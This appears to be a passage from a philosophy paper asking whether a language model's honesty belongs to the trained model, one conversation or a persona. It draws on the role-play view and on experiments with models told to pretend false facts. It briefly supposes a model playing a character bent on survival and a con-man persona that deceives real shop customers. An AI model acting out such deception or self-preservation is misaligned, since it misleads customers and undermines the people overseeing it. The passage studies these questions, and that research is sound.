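In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023) argue that we should think of conversational AI in general as playing a character. Their main example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a language model may never settle on an object. If we ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate its reply, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model likewise keeps open many characters consistent with the conversation so far, without committing to one. They also deny that there is a true character behind the roles.

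What the characters do still matters. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a model playing a character determined to survive could do as much harm as a model that really wanted to survive.

We can apply the same test to honesty. Suppose we generate a model's verdict on the lying salesman 100 times from the same point in a conversation. If it condemns him 55 times and defends him 45 times, we can infer little about any settled attitude from a single verdict. If it condemns him 99 times, something about the trained model and the prompt rules out almost every character who would defend him. The role-play view fits the first result much better than the second, although its defenders can say that in the second case the model is playing a very specific part.

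One reply is that the comparison with acting requires an actor. We explain an actress's lines by her own beliefs and her wish to give a good performance, so we don't credit her with her character's honesty. If a model has no attitudes of its own behind the role, we can't explain its behavior that way instead of by the character's attitudes. An interpretationist could then say that the character's attitudes are real, provided they predict its conduct well enough. Shanahan and colleagues could answer that a useful explanation is not enough, since we describe Hamlet's motives without thinking that anyone has them. But unlike Hamlet, a character that runs a shop's customer service can deceive real customers.

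Another reply is that models already treat pretending differently from believing. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinize its reasoning. They also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and it stopped accepting the fact once they removed the instruction. Document-trained models behaved quite differently in both respects, so describing all of these models as role-playing would hide an important difference.

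This reply only partly succeeds. Slocum and colleagues describe the pretending model as having stepped out of its usual truthful character. If that is right, they have distinguished what the usual character believes from what it pretends to believe. A defender of the role-play view can accept this distinction, because the usual character might itself be a role.

That leaves the question of what would hold the value if there is one. There are three main candidates:

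- **The trained model** is what fine-tuning changes, and it persists from one conversation to the next. But the same model can produce a scrupulous judge and a con man. If it holds the judge's values, we need some reason to say that it doesn't hold the con man's too.
- **One conversation** has its own record of promises, lies and corrections, so something like regret could occur within it. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session may produce a separate agent fits this candidate. But a value that lasts for ten minutes is a strange sort of value, and a model that serves a thousand customers at once would contain a thousand separate concerns for honesty.
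- **A persona** can recur across many conversations, with the same pattern of judgment and choice in each. It could even survive a change of model, if developers trained a new model toward the same character. But a persona is a pattern, and it affects nobody unless a particular model produces it in a particular conversation.

Most of the tests in earlier sections combine answers from hundreds of separate conversations with the same or similar prompts, so they are mainly evidence about a persona as one trained model produces it. The shop's owner needs to know about that persona, since she will use one model with one set of instructions.

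Further interventions can narrow down what the belief belongs to. If we tell the model about the battery convention in one conversation, other conversations won't be affected, so the changed belief belongs at most to that conversation. If we train the model on the convention, and its judgments change when it plays the judge but not when it plays the con man, the belief belongs to the judge persona. If they change in both roles, it belongs to something the personas share.

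Honesty needs a slightly different test, because a model playing a con man is supposed to lie. We could ask the model to play a con man in two settings. In the first, he cheats a customer in a short story. In the second, the model has the same instructions but is answering a real customer who wants to know how long the battery lasts. An honest actor would play the first part and refuse the second. If the model does the same, and can tell which customer is real, its honesty limits which roles it will play and when, so it can't be confined to the judge persona. If it cheats both customers equally readily, we have no evidence that its honesty extends beyond that persona.
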